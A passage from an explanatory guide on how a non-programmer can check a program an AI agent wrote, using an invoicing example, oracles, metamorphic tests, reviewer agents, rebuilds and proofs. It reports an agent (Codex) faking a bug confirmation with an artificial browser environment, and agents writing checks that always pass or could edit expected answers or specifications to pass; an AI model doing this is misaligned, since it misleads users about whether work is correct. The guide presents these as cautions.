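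At most two of the 28 repairs came from reading and editing the code without checking a particular requirement. One participant noticed while reading that the example didn't cover a rule about capital letters, tried a case that did, and saw it fail. Reading can help people decide what to try next, even if they can't tell from the code alone whether it is right.

People may also find more errors if they read while the agent is working. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built a spreadsheet agent called Pista, which they describe in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. Pista stops whenever it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and shows the user the formula and the cells involved. Sixteen people used both Pista and an ordinary agent, and Sabouri and colleagues report that with Pista they caught errors that a review at the end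 would have missed. In an earlier trial, eight people found very small steps tedious and large ones hard to check, and they often didn't know what to question.

### Reading with one question at a time

The written statement lists the rules the translator needs to check. Looking for each rule in the program is better than reading the program and asking whether it looks right. If the agent left out a surcharge, the translator could miss the omission when reading the code alone, but would notice it when no code matched that line of the statement. The agent can point to the few lines that carry out each rule and explain them.

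It also helps to keep each part small and to ask only one question about it.

| Question | What to look for in the invoicing program |
|---|---|
| Does something carry out every rule? | Lines for the word rate, the minimum, the surcharge and each exception |
| Are the numbers right? | 0.12, 40 and 25%, compared digit by digit with the statement |
| In what order do the rules apply? | A 200-word rush job should go from 24 to 40 and then to 50 |
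| What did the agent decide for itself? | For example, how the program rounds a fee or numbers an invoice |
| What can the program send, change or delete? | Every such action, and the approval that comes before it |

Someone who doesn't know code can still answer several of these questions. If the agent puts all the rates at the top of the program with plain labels, the translator can compare them with the statement. To let the translator check the order of the rules, the program can display each intermediate amount, as a spreadsheet does in its cells. Virk and Liu cite earlier work in which splitting AI-written code into extra spreadsheet columns made errors easier to diagnose.

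Other faults are hard to recognise without some knowledge of programming. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers were more likely than novices or professionals to report giving up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. If they ask the agent to "explain the program", they will probably get more text than they can judge. They will learn more by asking what happens to a job with no word count, and which line causes that.

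Reading is most valuable for the last question in the table, because sending, overwriting or deleting something can't always be undone. The agent should list every place where the program does any of these. The translator can also search the code for words such as "delete", "remove" and "send", though code can do these things under other names. If the list includes an action that the statement doesn't mention, the translator can have it removed before running the program on real files.

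## Testing against answers obtained elsewhere

The translator can also run the invoicing program on made-up jobs and compare each fee with the correct one, which must be obtained without using the program. Software testers call the source of the correct answer an "oracle". Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two traditional kinds: a known result and a reference program that generates results for comparison.

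The expected answers for a test can't come from the program being tested. If the translator enters a 200-word rush job, sees a fee of 40 and records 40 as correct, the program will pass that test even if the fee is wrong. The agent is hardly a better source, because if it misreads the request, the mistake affects both its code and its tests. An agent that wrongly applies the minimum fee after the rush surcharge will also expect 40, get 40 from the program, and report a pass.

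### Where a single user can get answers

For prices that the translator sets, the written statement and a pocket calculator are enough to work out the expected answers. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (Thorne and Ball, 2008) cites Panko's estimate that people get about 0.5% of simple tasks wrong, so someone who does 20 sums has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake. A mistake in an expected answer is usually harmless, because the answer won't match a correct program's output and the translator will check it again. It hides a fault only if the program gives the same wrong answer.

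Last year's invoices provide answers that nobody has to calculate and that clients have already accepted. They may contain old rates or old mistakes, and they won't include a short rush job if the translator has never had one. If the agent received the invoices as examples, it may have fitted the program to them, as the agents in *AgentSWE* did with the cases they could see, so it is better to keep some invoices from the agent and use them for testing.

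An official calculator is the best source of answers to test against when somebody else sets the rules. If the program adds sales tax or interest on late payments, the translator may misunderstand the rule as easily as the agent could, and a hand calculation would repeat the mistake. A tax authority's online calculator doesn't depend on either one's understanding, though the results are comparable only if the translator enters the same dates and options in both places. The calculator can't check the minimum fee, because that is the translator's own rule.

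### Six tests for the invoicing program

The translator's statement already contains worked cases. Two more jobs, of 333 and 334 words, test the point where the minimum fee stops applying.

| Job | Expected answer | Fee from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 120 | 120 |
| 200 words | 40 | 40 |
| 333 words | 40 | 40 |
| 334 words | 40.08 | 40.08 |
| 1,000 words, rush | 150 | 150 |
| 200 words, rush | 50 | 40 |

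At 0.12 per word, a 333-word job comes to 39.96, which the minimum charge raises to 40, and a 334-word job comes to 40.08, which is unchanged. If the agent had turned the minimum into a rule that every job under 350 words costs 40, the 200-word and 1,000-word jobs would still be priced correctly, but the 334-word job would cost 40 instead of 40.08. The translator would have to compare the amounts to the cent to notice the error.

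The program passes five of the six tests. Only the last one, in which the minimum and the surcharge both affect the fee, exposes the misreading.

The length of that job matters too. A 333-word rush job should also cost 50, but the program charges 49.95, and someone in a hurry might mistake the five-cent difference for rounding. At 200 words, the fee is wrong by 10. Jobs at the edge of a rule are good for finding a wrong limit, but the translator also needs to test jobs well inside the range where the rule applies.

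### Relations that must hold between results

Few people will work out more than a few dozen answers by hand. Metamorphic testing instead checks relations, which are rules about how two results must compare. A computer can check a relation on thousands of invented jobs, even if nobody knows what any of the results should be, but the check catches a fault only if the fault breaks the relation.

| Relation | Example | Fees from the faulty program | Does it reveal the fault? |
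|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the same jobs in a different order leaves their total unchanged | A 1,000-word ordinary job and a 200-word rush job | 120 + 40 = 160 and 40 + 120 = 160 | No |
| Doubling the length of a job above the minimum doubles its fee | Rush jobs of 1,000 and 2,000 words | 150 and 300 | No |
| A rush job costs 1.25 times as much as an ordinary job of the same length | Jobs of 200 words | 40 for both | Yes |

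The total in the first example should be 170, but it is 160 in either order. The second relation applies only to jobs too long for the minimum to matter, so it can't detect a mistake in how the minimum works.

Even the third relation fails only on jobs of up to 333 words, so testing it at 1,000 words would not reveal the fault. If the computer picks lengths at random between 1 and 2,000 words, about one job in six reveals it. Ten random jobs have an 84% chance of revealing it, and 20 have a 97% chance.

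A relation can also be wrong. Suppose the translator forgets that doubling the word count doubles the price only above the minimum charge, and compares a 300-word rush job with a 600-word one. A correct program would fail this test because it charges 50 and 90, while the faulty program would pass because it charges 45 and 90.

Some faults change both results in the same way. If the agent had typed a rate of 0.21 instead of 0.12, a 1,000-word job would cost 210 and a rush job of the same length 262.50, which is still 1.25 times as much. Checking this ratio would miss the wrong rate, but a single hand calculation would reveal it, so relations can't fully replace exact answers.

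The translator should supply the relations, as well as the expected answers. The translator takes "25% extra" to mean 25% more than the same job would otherwise cost, with no exceptions. An agent that had misread the rule would probably add an exception for short jobs to the relation.

Relations that software infers from an existing program have a similar weakness. If the program already contains a fault, tests based on those relations may treat its effects as normal. Roy, van Deursen and Hermans (2018) meant their method for faults introduced later. They had software infer relations from eight spreadsheets, turned the relations into tests, and then seeded the spreadsheets with faults. The share of faults that the tests detected varied widely between spreadsheets.

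### How well people test their own spreadsheets

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues at Oregon State University ran about two dozen studies of how non-programmers test and repair spreadsheets. Their best-known method is "What You See Is What You Test", or WYSIWYT, which they built into a research spreadsheet called Forms/3. In *WYSIWYT testing in the spreadsheet paradigm* (2000), Rothermel, Cook and colleagues asked whether the method could bring some of the benefits of formal testing to the informal way people work with spreadsheets.

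In WYSIWYT, every formula cell starts with a red border. When users see a value they believe is correct, they tick the cell, which also counts as a test of the cells that feed into that cell. The borders turn from red through purple to blue as the ticked results use more of the connections between formulas. If the user changes a formula, the colours change at once to show what now needs testing.

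In two controlled experiments, people with WYSIWYT tested more of these connections with fewer redundant tests, and made more correct changes to a spreadsheet, than people without it (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004, *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers*). They also judged more realistically whether their spreadsheets still contained errors. Nearly all the group's studies used second- and third-year business students.

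A blue border doesn't prove that a formula is right, though. Suppose the invoicing program were a spreadsheet in which one cell adds the surcharge and the next takes the larger of that amount and 40. The translator could turn both borders blue by ticking two correct fees, 120 for an ordinary 1,000-word job and 150 for a rush job of the same length. These two jobs use every connection between the formulas, but they don't test a short rush job.

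Users could also press a button called Help Me Test, which searched for inputs that would use an untested connection and usually found some within four seconds. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the group's studies, describes a trial in which six people with the button did much better at changing a spreadsheet than six without it. People tried their own values first and turned to the button when testing got harder. But the button supplied only inputs, so users still had to know whether the result was correct.

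Users often misjudge whether a program's output is correct. Ruthruff and Burnett (2005), in *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging*, report that 4.3% of users' judgements were wrong in one study and nearly 25% in a later one, where the mistakes affected 74% of participants' attempts to find faults.

These mistakes matter partly because the software uses the judgements to suggest where a fault might be. When a user marks a value as wrong, it shades the formulas that could be responsible. Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel compared several ways of choosing the shading in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (2005). They used the judgements of 20 students without programming experience, who had tested a gradebook and a payroll spreadsheet containing faults that other end users had made. In one version, two ticks cancel out one mark against a formula. A user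 who ticks a wrong value therefore makes the faulty formula look less suspicious.

WYSIWYT users see a result before they judge it, which makes it easy to accept a plausible figure, such as 40 for a 200-word rush job. Writing down the expected answer before running the program is probably safer, because the translator then only has to compare two numbers. These studies didn't test that approach.

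Software can be good at choosing which inputs to test. Abraham and Erwig (2008) built an Excel extension that generates test cases, asks the user whether the outputs are right, and proposes repairs. In their evaluation, the generated cases detected up to 93% of single seeded faults and up to 98% of pairs of faults. Such a tool helps only if the user answers its questions correctly.

### Limits that users write

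The Oregon group also let users set limits on a cell's value, which programmers call assertions. In a payroll spreadsheet, for example, a user might enter a limit of 0 to 8 hours for each weekday and 0 to 40 for all five together. The software uses the formula for the total to calculate its range from the daily limits. If the formula counts Tuesday twice, that range is 0 to 48. This conflicts with the user's limit of 0 to 40, so the software circles the conflict in red.

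Burnett, Cook and Pendse tested this with 59 end users. All of them had WYSIWYT, and one group also had limits that the researchers had written in advance. That group found significantly more faults and found them faster.

Wilson, Burnett and colleagues then studied whether people would write limits themselves, in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*. They asked 16 business students to test and repair two spreadsheets, without telling them about limits. They had Help Me Test suggest limits that were usually bad, such as −1 to 0 hours for Monday, to make the students curious enough to correct them.

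Fifteen of the 16 students wrote limits, 279 in total, and 95% of these were identical to limits the research team had devised earlier. On average, students took more than 13 minutes to enter their first limit in the first task, but less than four in the second. The software circled 93 violations and conflicts, and in 48 of these cases the student then corrected the formula before time ran out. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have found some of those faults anyway.

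The translator can also use limits to check the invoicing program, but only some correct limits will reveal the fault. The faulty program never breaks the limit "No fee is below 40". It does break "No rush fee is below 50" when it calculates the fee for a 200-word rush job.

Thorne and Ball accept that the Oregon methods catch errors, but object that one experiment reported how many of the detected errors people corrected, not how many they had missed. This is less of a problem for the comparison with 59 users, since both groups debugged the same spreadsheets. Thorne and Ball also ask whether overconfident users would test anything at all. That objection is more serious for private programs, because a researcher asked the students to test their spreadsheets, and nobody will ask the translator to test the program.

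### Tests written by agents

An agent can write hundreds of tests in the time the translator needs to work out six answers. The evidence on how good these tests are comes mostly from programmers' own experience, so it gives no reliable figure for how often the tests find real faults.

Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* draws on a decade at a chip company that tested unusually thoroughly, and on conversations with other engineers. The engineers who cared about testing all rated the tests that agents write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Most of the people who praised these tests had done little testing before. One compiler engineer found agents very bad at trying the awkward combinations that expose faults. For the invoicing program, agents would write many tests of the minimum and the surcharge separately, but none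 of a short rush job, where both apply.

Luu got better results by having agents write programs that generate large numbers of random tests. As of June 2026, these tests found real and often serious faults within minutes in most projects, though they missed basic cases. On average, they found more faults and raised fewer false alarms than an agent that Luu simply asked to look for bugs. To get good coverage, Luu still had to explain how the inputs should vary. The translator could ask for a random mix of short and long jobs, both ordinary and rush, and have the agent check each against the 1.25 relation.

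Agents sometimes produce misleading tests. In mid-2025, Luu asked Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, reported that a test had confirmed it, and supplied a video of the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. Luu tried both versions by hand and discovered that the agent had created an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. The translator can avoid such deception by entering the 200-word rush job in the real program and reading the fee from the invoice.

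A test can pass without checking anything. In *Vibe coding case study*, ezyang describes using about 150 requests to Codex to build a tool for exploring data. Some early tests could read results left over from a previous query, so they might have passed even if the new query did nothing.

The remedy was to have the agent write a test from a bug report, confirm that the test failed, and only then repair the program. In one case, the agent first showed that the program rejected a column name typed in lower case. A test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards at least responds to the fault. It also helped that the bug reports came from ezyang, who knew how the tool should behave. Similarly, the translator can tell the agent that a 200-word rush job should cost 50, and ask to see the test fail before the agent changes anything.

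### Checks that compare a program with itself

Many programs built by agents include built-in checks. In the MBABench-2.0 trial of financial spreadsheets, Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often based these checks on their own calculations, so the checks mainly showed that a workbook was internally consistent.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest past values. An average always falls within that range, so the check would pass however unrealistic the forecast was. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate of any agent, and all its sense checks compared results only with other figures in the same workbook.

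Checking a program's output against its own calculations can catch some mistakes, such as a total that leaves out a row. But if an invoicing program checked that the total on an invoice equals the fee it had calculated, and both were wrongly 40, the check would pass.

The summary of the checks can also be wrong. Dozens of workbooks, from several agents, had a master flag that could show "OK" even when some of the checks were broken. In one, Grok 4.6's flag counted the cells showing "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. A broken check shows an error such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the flag ignored it. A safer flag would count the passes and show "OK" only if every check had passed.

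A simple way to test a check is to make it fail on purpose. The translator can change the expected answer for the 1,000-word job from 120 to 121 and run the tests again. If the summary still shows "OK", the translator shouldn't trust it.

### Who may change the expected answers

When a test fails, an agent can make it pass by repairing the program or by changing the expected answer. The translator should therefore keep the expected answers in a separate file that the agent can test against but not edit. The agent can report the job, the expected fee and the actual fee side by side, so the translator can see any mismatch without reading code. It is also worth entering a few jobs by hand, including some the agent has never seen.

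Expected answers sometimes have to change because the rules change. ezyang's tests rarely needed updating, since later requests mostly added details and didn't reverse earlier decisions. But one request changed a default setting that many tests relied on, so large numbers of them failed, and the agent ran out of time trying to sort out the failures.

Adding a 10% discount for regular clients, for example, shouldn't change the expected answer of 50 for a 200-word rush job from a client who isn't a regular. If the agent proposes changing that answer to 45, it may have given everyone the discount.

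## Using other agents, rebuilds and proofs

The translator's reading and tests depend on what the translator thinks to check. A company that wants a second opinion can have another programmer review the program, have a separate team build a second version and compare the results, or have specialists prove mathematically that the program follows its rules. These checks used to cost far more than a small invoicing program is worth, but an agent can now attempt any of them cheaply.

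Any of these checks could miss the fault that makes the program charge 40 instead of 50 for a 200-word rush job. The first agent misread an ambiguous request, and a second agent may misread it the same way.

### Review by a second agent

Agents can review other agents' work quite accurately if they have detailed instructions. Poeltl and colleagues used an agent, which they call a judge, to grade the spreadsheets in MBABench-2.0, and measured how often it was wrong. The judge ran on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and checked each workbook against up to 109 written criteria, such as whether the row labels were clear.

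For each criterion, the researchers first prepared two versions of a correct workbook, one that clearly met the criterion and one in which the task's author had planted a violation. The judge graded every version three times. It missed 3.4% of the planted violations and raised false alarms on 0.31% of the clean versions. Experts then graded 12 workbooks that agents had produced. The judge missed 11.1% of the violations the experts found, and its false-alarm rate was 1.82%.

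The miss rate was about three times as high on real work, perhaps because real violations, unlike the planted ones, are often ambiguous. A flawless workbook checked against 109 criteria would still receive about two false alarms.

A user who just asks a second agent whether a program is right shouldn't expect such low rates. The judge had a precise question for each criterion, and the agents it graded had received written standards to follow. The researchers compared the final figures with the experts' answers automatically, so the judge didn't have to decide whether those were correct. A reviewer without criteria or correct answers to compare against has to work out from the request what the program should do, which is where the first agent went wrong.

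*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged correct programs as failing their stated requirements. Such false alarms can waste time, and if the translator passes one on to the first agent, that agent may change a rule that was right.

Asking a reviewing agent to reconsider its own findings seems to help. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested reviewing agents on 174 verified defects in proposed code changes. With every model, reconsidering increased both the share of known defects found and the share of comments that were useful. But each case contained only one known defect, so the test doesn't show how many of a program's faults a reviewer would find.

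Adding more reviewers may not help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some with explicit orders to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. The flaw didn't exist, and a single practical test showed this. The paper also reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its programme of rewards for finding bugs after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed ones below 5%. (Many of the people who sent them may have checked nothing, so careful use of a reviewer should do better.)

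The translator can test an objection in the same way. The reviewer should have to name a job, the fee the program charges and the fee the written statement requires. The translator then enters the job in the program to check the first fee and works out the second on a calculator. If the reviewer claims that the program charges 40 for a 200-word rush job and should charge 50, the translator can check both numbers within a minute. If the reviewer gives no example, the translator should ask for one before changing the program.

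This reduces false alarms but not missed faults. To miss fewer faults, the reviewer needs the written statement as its criteria and should check the software against one rule at a time. A second run may also find faults that the first missed, since Poeltl and colleagues' judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 90% of the points it graded.

### Different models, same mistakes

A reviewer from a different company may have somewhat different weaknesses from the agent that built the software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and found that this happened more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. But agreement was also higher among the more accurate models, so two excellent models from competing companies may still make many of the same mistakes.

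*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because a question has only a few wrong options. Even so, a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

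Agents that build things show the same pattern. In the MBABench-2.0 task covering ten years of a company's daily finances, agents had to report how much cash had moved through certain share-capital accounts. The answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents reported the accounts' balance, 933.6 million. Comparing any two of these seven answers would not have revealed the error, because they all gave the same figure, about 35 times too large.

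So the translator gains something from using a different company's agent as a reviewer, but shouldn't count each agent that agrees as a separate confirmation.

### Building the program twice

An independent rebuild is a second program written from the same requirements without looking at the first. A computer can run both on thousands of made-up inputs and list every difference, without anyone having to work out the correct answers beforehand.

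In 1998, Lukasik rebuilt two large spreadsheets in a financial modelling language. According to Panko, comparing the versions revealed errors in 2.2% of the cells in one spreadsheet and 2.5% in the other. Panko thinks the method probably caught a large majority of the errors. That seems plausible for slips, because someone who points to the wrong cell in a spreadsheet is unlikely to make the matching mistake in another language. But two spreadsheets are very little evidence, and the comparison wouldn't have revealed an error that both versions shared.

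Engineers had already used the idea in safety systems. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed by more than a set amount. On part of the Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. The reliability calculations for such systems generally assumed that separately built programs fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would both fail on the same run once in a million runs.

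*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a large test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote the missile-interceptor program that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later gave to agents. The students weren't allowed to discuss it with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

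Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Programmers with little in common made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The programs may have shared faults because testing removes individual slips first and leaves common misconceptions.

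### Why separate versions fail together

Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail together even if their builders work completely independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

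Suppose that 1% of jobs are hard, and that any program has a 50% chance of getting a hard job wrong and never gets an easy one wrong. Each program then fails on 0.5% of jobs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard jobs, which is one job in 400. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.5% of 0.5%, or one job in 40,000. The same effect makes a second human reader less useful than expected. For the invoicing program, short rush jobs are the hard inputs.

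Agents' programs also fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the trial by Ron and colleagues, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with an expected rate of about 115. Many of the programs contained the same mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

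Using a different agent only slightly reduced the overlap in failures. When two programs both had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. Changing the programming language didn't prevent the overlap either.

These counts also show how well a rebuild can expose faults. Suppose someone compares one of the 21 faulty programs with another of the 48, chosen at random. There is about a one-in-four chance that the other program fails on exactly the same inputs, in which case the comparison would probably show nothing. In the other three-quarters of cases, the million inputs would reveal at least one difference. That is a good result for a check that takes little effort, but it needs many inputs because most of the faulty programs failed fewer than 1,000 times in a million.

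Ron and colleagues also calculated what would happen if three programs voted on each result. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, and no group of three failed more than 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removes a fault unless two of the three programs share it, and shared faults are the main danger when a request is ambiguous.

### Comparing two invoicing programs

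The translator can start a new session, preferably with another company's agent, and give it the original request but no access to the first program. That request still leaves open whether to apply the minimum or the surcharge first.

If 80% of agents read the request as applying the minimum charge last, there is an 80% chance that the rebuild repeats the first program's fault. If it does, both programs charge 40 for the 200-word rush job and agree on every other job, so the translator becomes more confident in a wrong price.

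If the second agent applies the minimum first, a test on 1,000 random jobs of 1 to 2,000 words, half of them rush jobs, should show the programs disagreeing on about 83. Every disagreement will be on a rush job of 333 words or fewer, so even someone who can't read either program can see which rule is behind it.

The translator then has to decide that the right answer is 50, add the rule to the written statement, and have the first program corrected. Asking a third agent to break the tie would only show which reading is more common among agents.

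A rebuild from the finished statement is better for finding ordinary programming faults. The statement settles the order of the rules, so any remaining difference between the programs is more likely to mean that one of them is wrong. But any mistake in the statement itself will appear in both programs, so a rebuild from the original request is more useful for finding unclear rules.

Some differences between versions don't matter. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers, because in an earlier experiment tiny differences in calculation had looked like failures. If the translator's program adds sales tax, two versions may differ by a cent because one rounds each line of the invoice and the other rounds the total. The translator should settle the rounding rule first, since hundreds of one-cent differences could hide a more important one.

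### Proving that a program follows its rules

Even a million test runs cover only the inputs in those runs. A proof can cover every possible input. It needs a formal specification, which states the rules in mathematical notation. For a job of w words, the translator's rules are:

- ordinary fee = max(0.12w, 40)
- rush fee = 1.25 × max(0.12w, 40)

A proof tool such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, turns the program and its specification into logical statements. Without running the program, it tries to prove that the two agree for every allowed word count w. The faulty program calculates a rush fee as max(1.25 × 0.12w, 40), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The proof can't succeed because at 200 words the program gives 40 and the specification requires 50.

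Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, argues that agents make proofs more necessary. AI models produce the most likely answer, which can be wrong, and small chances of error compound in a large program. Meyer proposes that AI should help write both the program and the specification, while a proof tool checks at each step whether they agree. When a proof fails, the developer corrects the program, the specification or both, and tries again.

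Recent results support using failed proofs as feedback. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model write Java programs to control a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. Software converted each program into formal models for three checking tools, then turned every failure into instructions for the next attempt. All 15 runs with this feedback ended with fully verified code. None of the 30 single attempts without feedback did, nor did any run in which the model was told only whether its code compiled. The programs were roughly 220 to 620 lines long, about the size of many private tools.

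Models did much worse in older tests. Wei and colleagues cite one in which models produced complete verified solutions in the language Lean for about one problem in 161. The newer result comes from only three control programs in a restricted form of Java, but it shows that an agent with good feedback can get a small program to pass the proof tools' checks.

People still had to decide what to prove. Wei and colleagues wrote between 23 and 81 separate requirements for each program, which they describe as a considerable effort. Meyer agrees that specifying a program is about as hard as programming it. Meyer also puts small personal applications in a "casual" category, where some deviation from ideal behaviour is acceptable. That is reasonable for a smoothie calculator, but less so for a program that bills clients or deletes files.

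A proof can't show that the specification is what the user meant. Suppose the agent that misread the request also writes the specification, and gives the rush fee as max(1.25 × 0.12w, 40). The proof then establishes that the program will charge 40 for every 200-word rush job. A translator who sees only the word "verified" may be less inclined to check the price.

The translator can test the specification with the same worked cases as the program. If the specification gives 120 for an ordinary job of 1,000 words but 40 for a rush job of 200, the translator can see that it is wrong without understanding the notation. As with the expected answers, the agent shouldn't be free to change the specification when a proof fails, because it could weaken the rules until the program meets them.

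Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, not to the real world. A proof that the program calculates fees correctly doesn't show that the PDF contains the last line of the invoice or that the email service uses the right address. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problem. A pricing formula is a good candidate for proof, but the translator can also check it quite well with a few worked cases and a rebuild.

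Proofs are more valuable for things that must never happen. Tests can't show that the program will never overwrite an old invoice or reuse an invoice number, because the failure might depend on a rare sequence of events. A proof can cover every sequence, as long as it describes the stored files correctly and nothing but the program can change them.

### Which check suits which error

The three checks overlap less if each gets the task it does best.

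| Error | Most suitable check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number or a missing rule that the statement includes | A second agent that compares the program with the statement line by line | The reviewer misses it or objects to correct code |
| A request with two possible meanings | A rebuild from the original request | Both agents choose the same meaning |
| A fault that affects only unusual jobs | A rebuild from the statement, compared on thousands of random jobs | Both programs find the same jobs hard |
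| An action that must never happen | A proof, or a review of every place where the program sends, changes or deletes something | The formal description leaves out part of the real system |
| A misreading that most agents share | A worked case from the translator | The translator doesn't think of the case |
| A rule that the translator forgot to mention | A comparison with old invoices | The situation has never come up before |

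The last two rows need the translator, because other agents can't know what the translator meant or forgot. If the translator forgot to mention that one old client still pays an hourly rate, that client's next invoice will be wrong even if a second agent approves the program, a rebuild matches it and a proof succeeds.

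## Deciding when to stop checking

The translator could go on checking the invoicing program for months, since there is always another job to try or another agent to ask. Experiments with spreadsheets suggest that feeling sure the program is right is a poor reason to stop, because people usually feel sure of their work even when they have made an error.

### How sure people are and how often they are right

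In *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets* (1987), Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced developers build three spreadsheets each from written problems. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and every developer made at least one error. About five of the spreadsheets were wrong only because they left something out. Yet on average the developers rated themselves "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

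"Quite confident" was the fourth point on a five-point scale, so it may mean only moderate confidence, as Panko (2003) points out in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*. Panko therefore asked 80 information systems students to estimate the probability that a spreadsheet they had just built contained an error. The spreadsheet was a two-year income statement, which 35 of the students built alone and 45 built in groups of three.

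| | Average estimate | Spreadsheets with an error |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 18% | 86% |
| Groups of three | 13% | 27% |

Half of the people working alone put the chance that they had made an error at 10% or less. Panko later showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone whether they were among the few who had got it right. Well over half raised their hands.

The groups' estimates were closer to the truth mainly because the groups made fewer errors. Their error rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of people working alone, but their estimates were only five points lower.

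In a second experiment, Panko tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, a harder version of the income statement and a bid to build a wall. Before they started, 28 of them read that 80% of earlier participants had got the income statement wrong and 40% had got the wall bid wrong. The other 27 received no warning.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
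| Average estimate of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Average estimate of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Spreadsheets with an error | 69% | 57% |
| People who got both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The warning made people less sure and apparently more accurate. But the last row compares two people out of 27 with seven out of 28, so the improvement is small in absolute terms and may be partly due to chance. Three-quarters of the people who read the warning still got at least one spreadsheet wrong. Panko also couldn't measure whether they would test their work more thoroughly in future.

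### Why confidence stays high

Panko's first explanation is that unnoticed errors give no feedback. A developer who never tests a spreadsheet finishes sooner and usually hears of no problem, so skipping the test seems to have been the right choice. Experience alone doesn't correct this. Panko cites research in which expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of every hand, judged their own accuracy well. Blackjack dealers, who deal just as many hands but have no reason to analyse them, were no better at judging their accuracy than people who weren't dealers.

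Second, catching errors makes people more confident. Across both groups in the second experiment, participants' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards. Panko compares this to a ship simulator study in which skilled officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and became more confident each time they avoided a collision. The translator may also become more confident when the agent hits an error message and repairs the code. The repair shows that the agent can fix errors that produce a message, but a wrong fee doesn't produce one.

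Third, confidence falls much less than accuracy when a task gets harder. In the second experiment, people who got no warning estimated almost the same error rate for both tasks after building, 30% for the income statement and 31% for the wall. The actual rates were 85% and 52%.

People also seem to have little sense of how small risks add up. Panko asked the same participants for the chance of an error in a single cell, and their average answer was 12.5%. At that rate, the wall spreadsheet, which had 25 cells, would have a 96% chance of containing at least one error, about three times the chance they gave for the whole spreadsheet.

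### People who did not write the program

All these people were judging their own work, whereas the translator is judging an agent's, which might make it easier to be sceptical. Panko's results on this are mixed. In the first experiment, those who worked alone thought others would make errors slightly more often than they had themselves, 22% of the time compared with 18%. In the second, people expected others to do better than they had.

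Readers can be too trusting. Panko describes a 1996 study by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson in which people looked at four spreadsheets, long or short and neatly or poorly formatted. They had the most confidence in the long, neat one, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. Agents tend to produce long, neat work, so the translator should not trust the software more because its code is tidy or its invoice is well designed.

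In a survey of 162 people who build with AI by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers, novices and professionals all tended to agree that AI-written code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly. When asked whether they trust code they don't fully understand, they typically gave neutral or near-neutral answers.

This is more caution than Panko's students showed, but it concerns AI-written code in general. Panko's students probably also knew that spreadsheets often contain errors, and still thought their own were fine. The survey did not test whether users of agents are overconfident, which would require asking them how likely a particular program is to be wrong and then checking the program.

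### Overconfidence, lack of skill or the cost of checking

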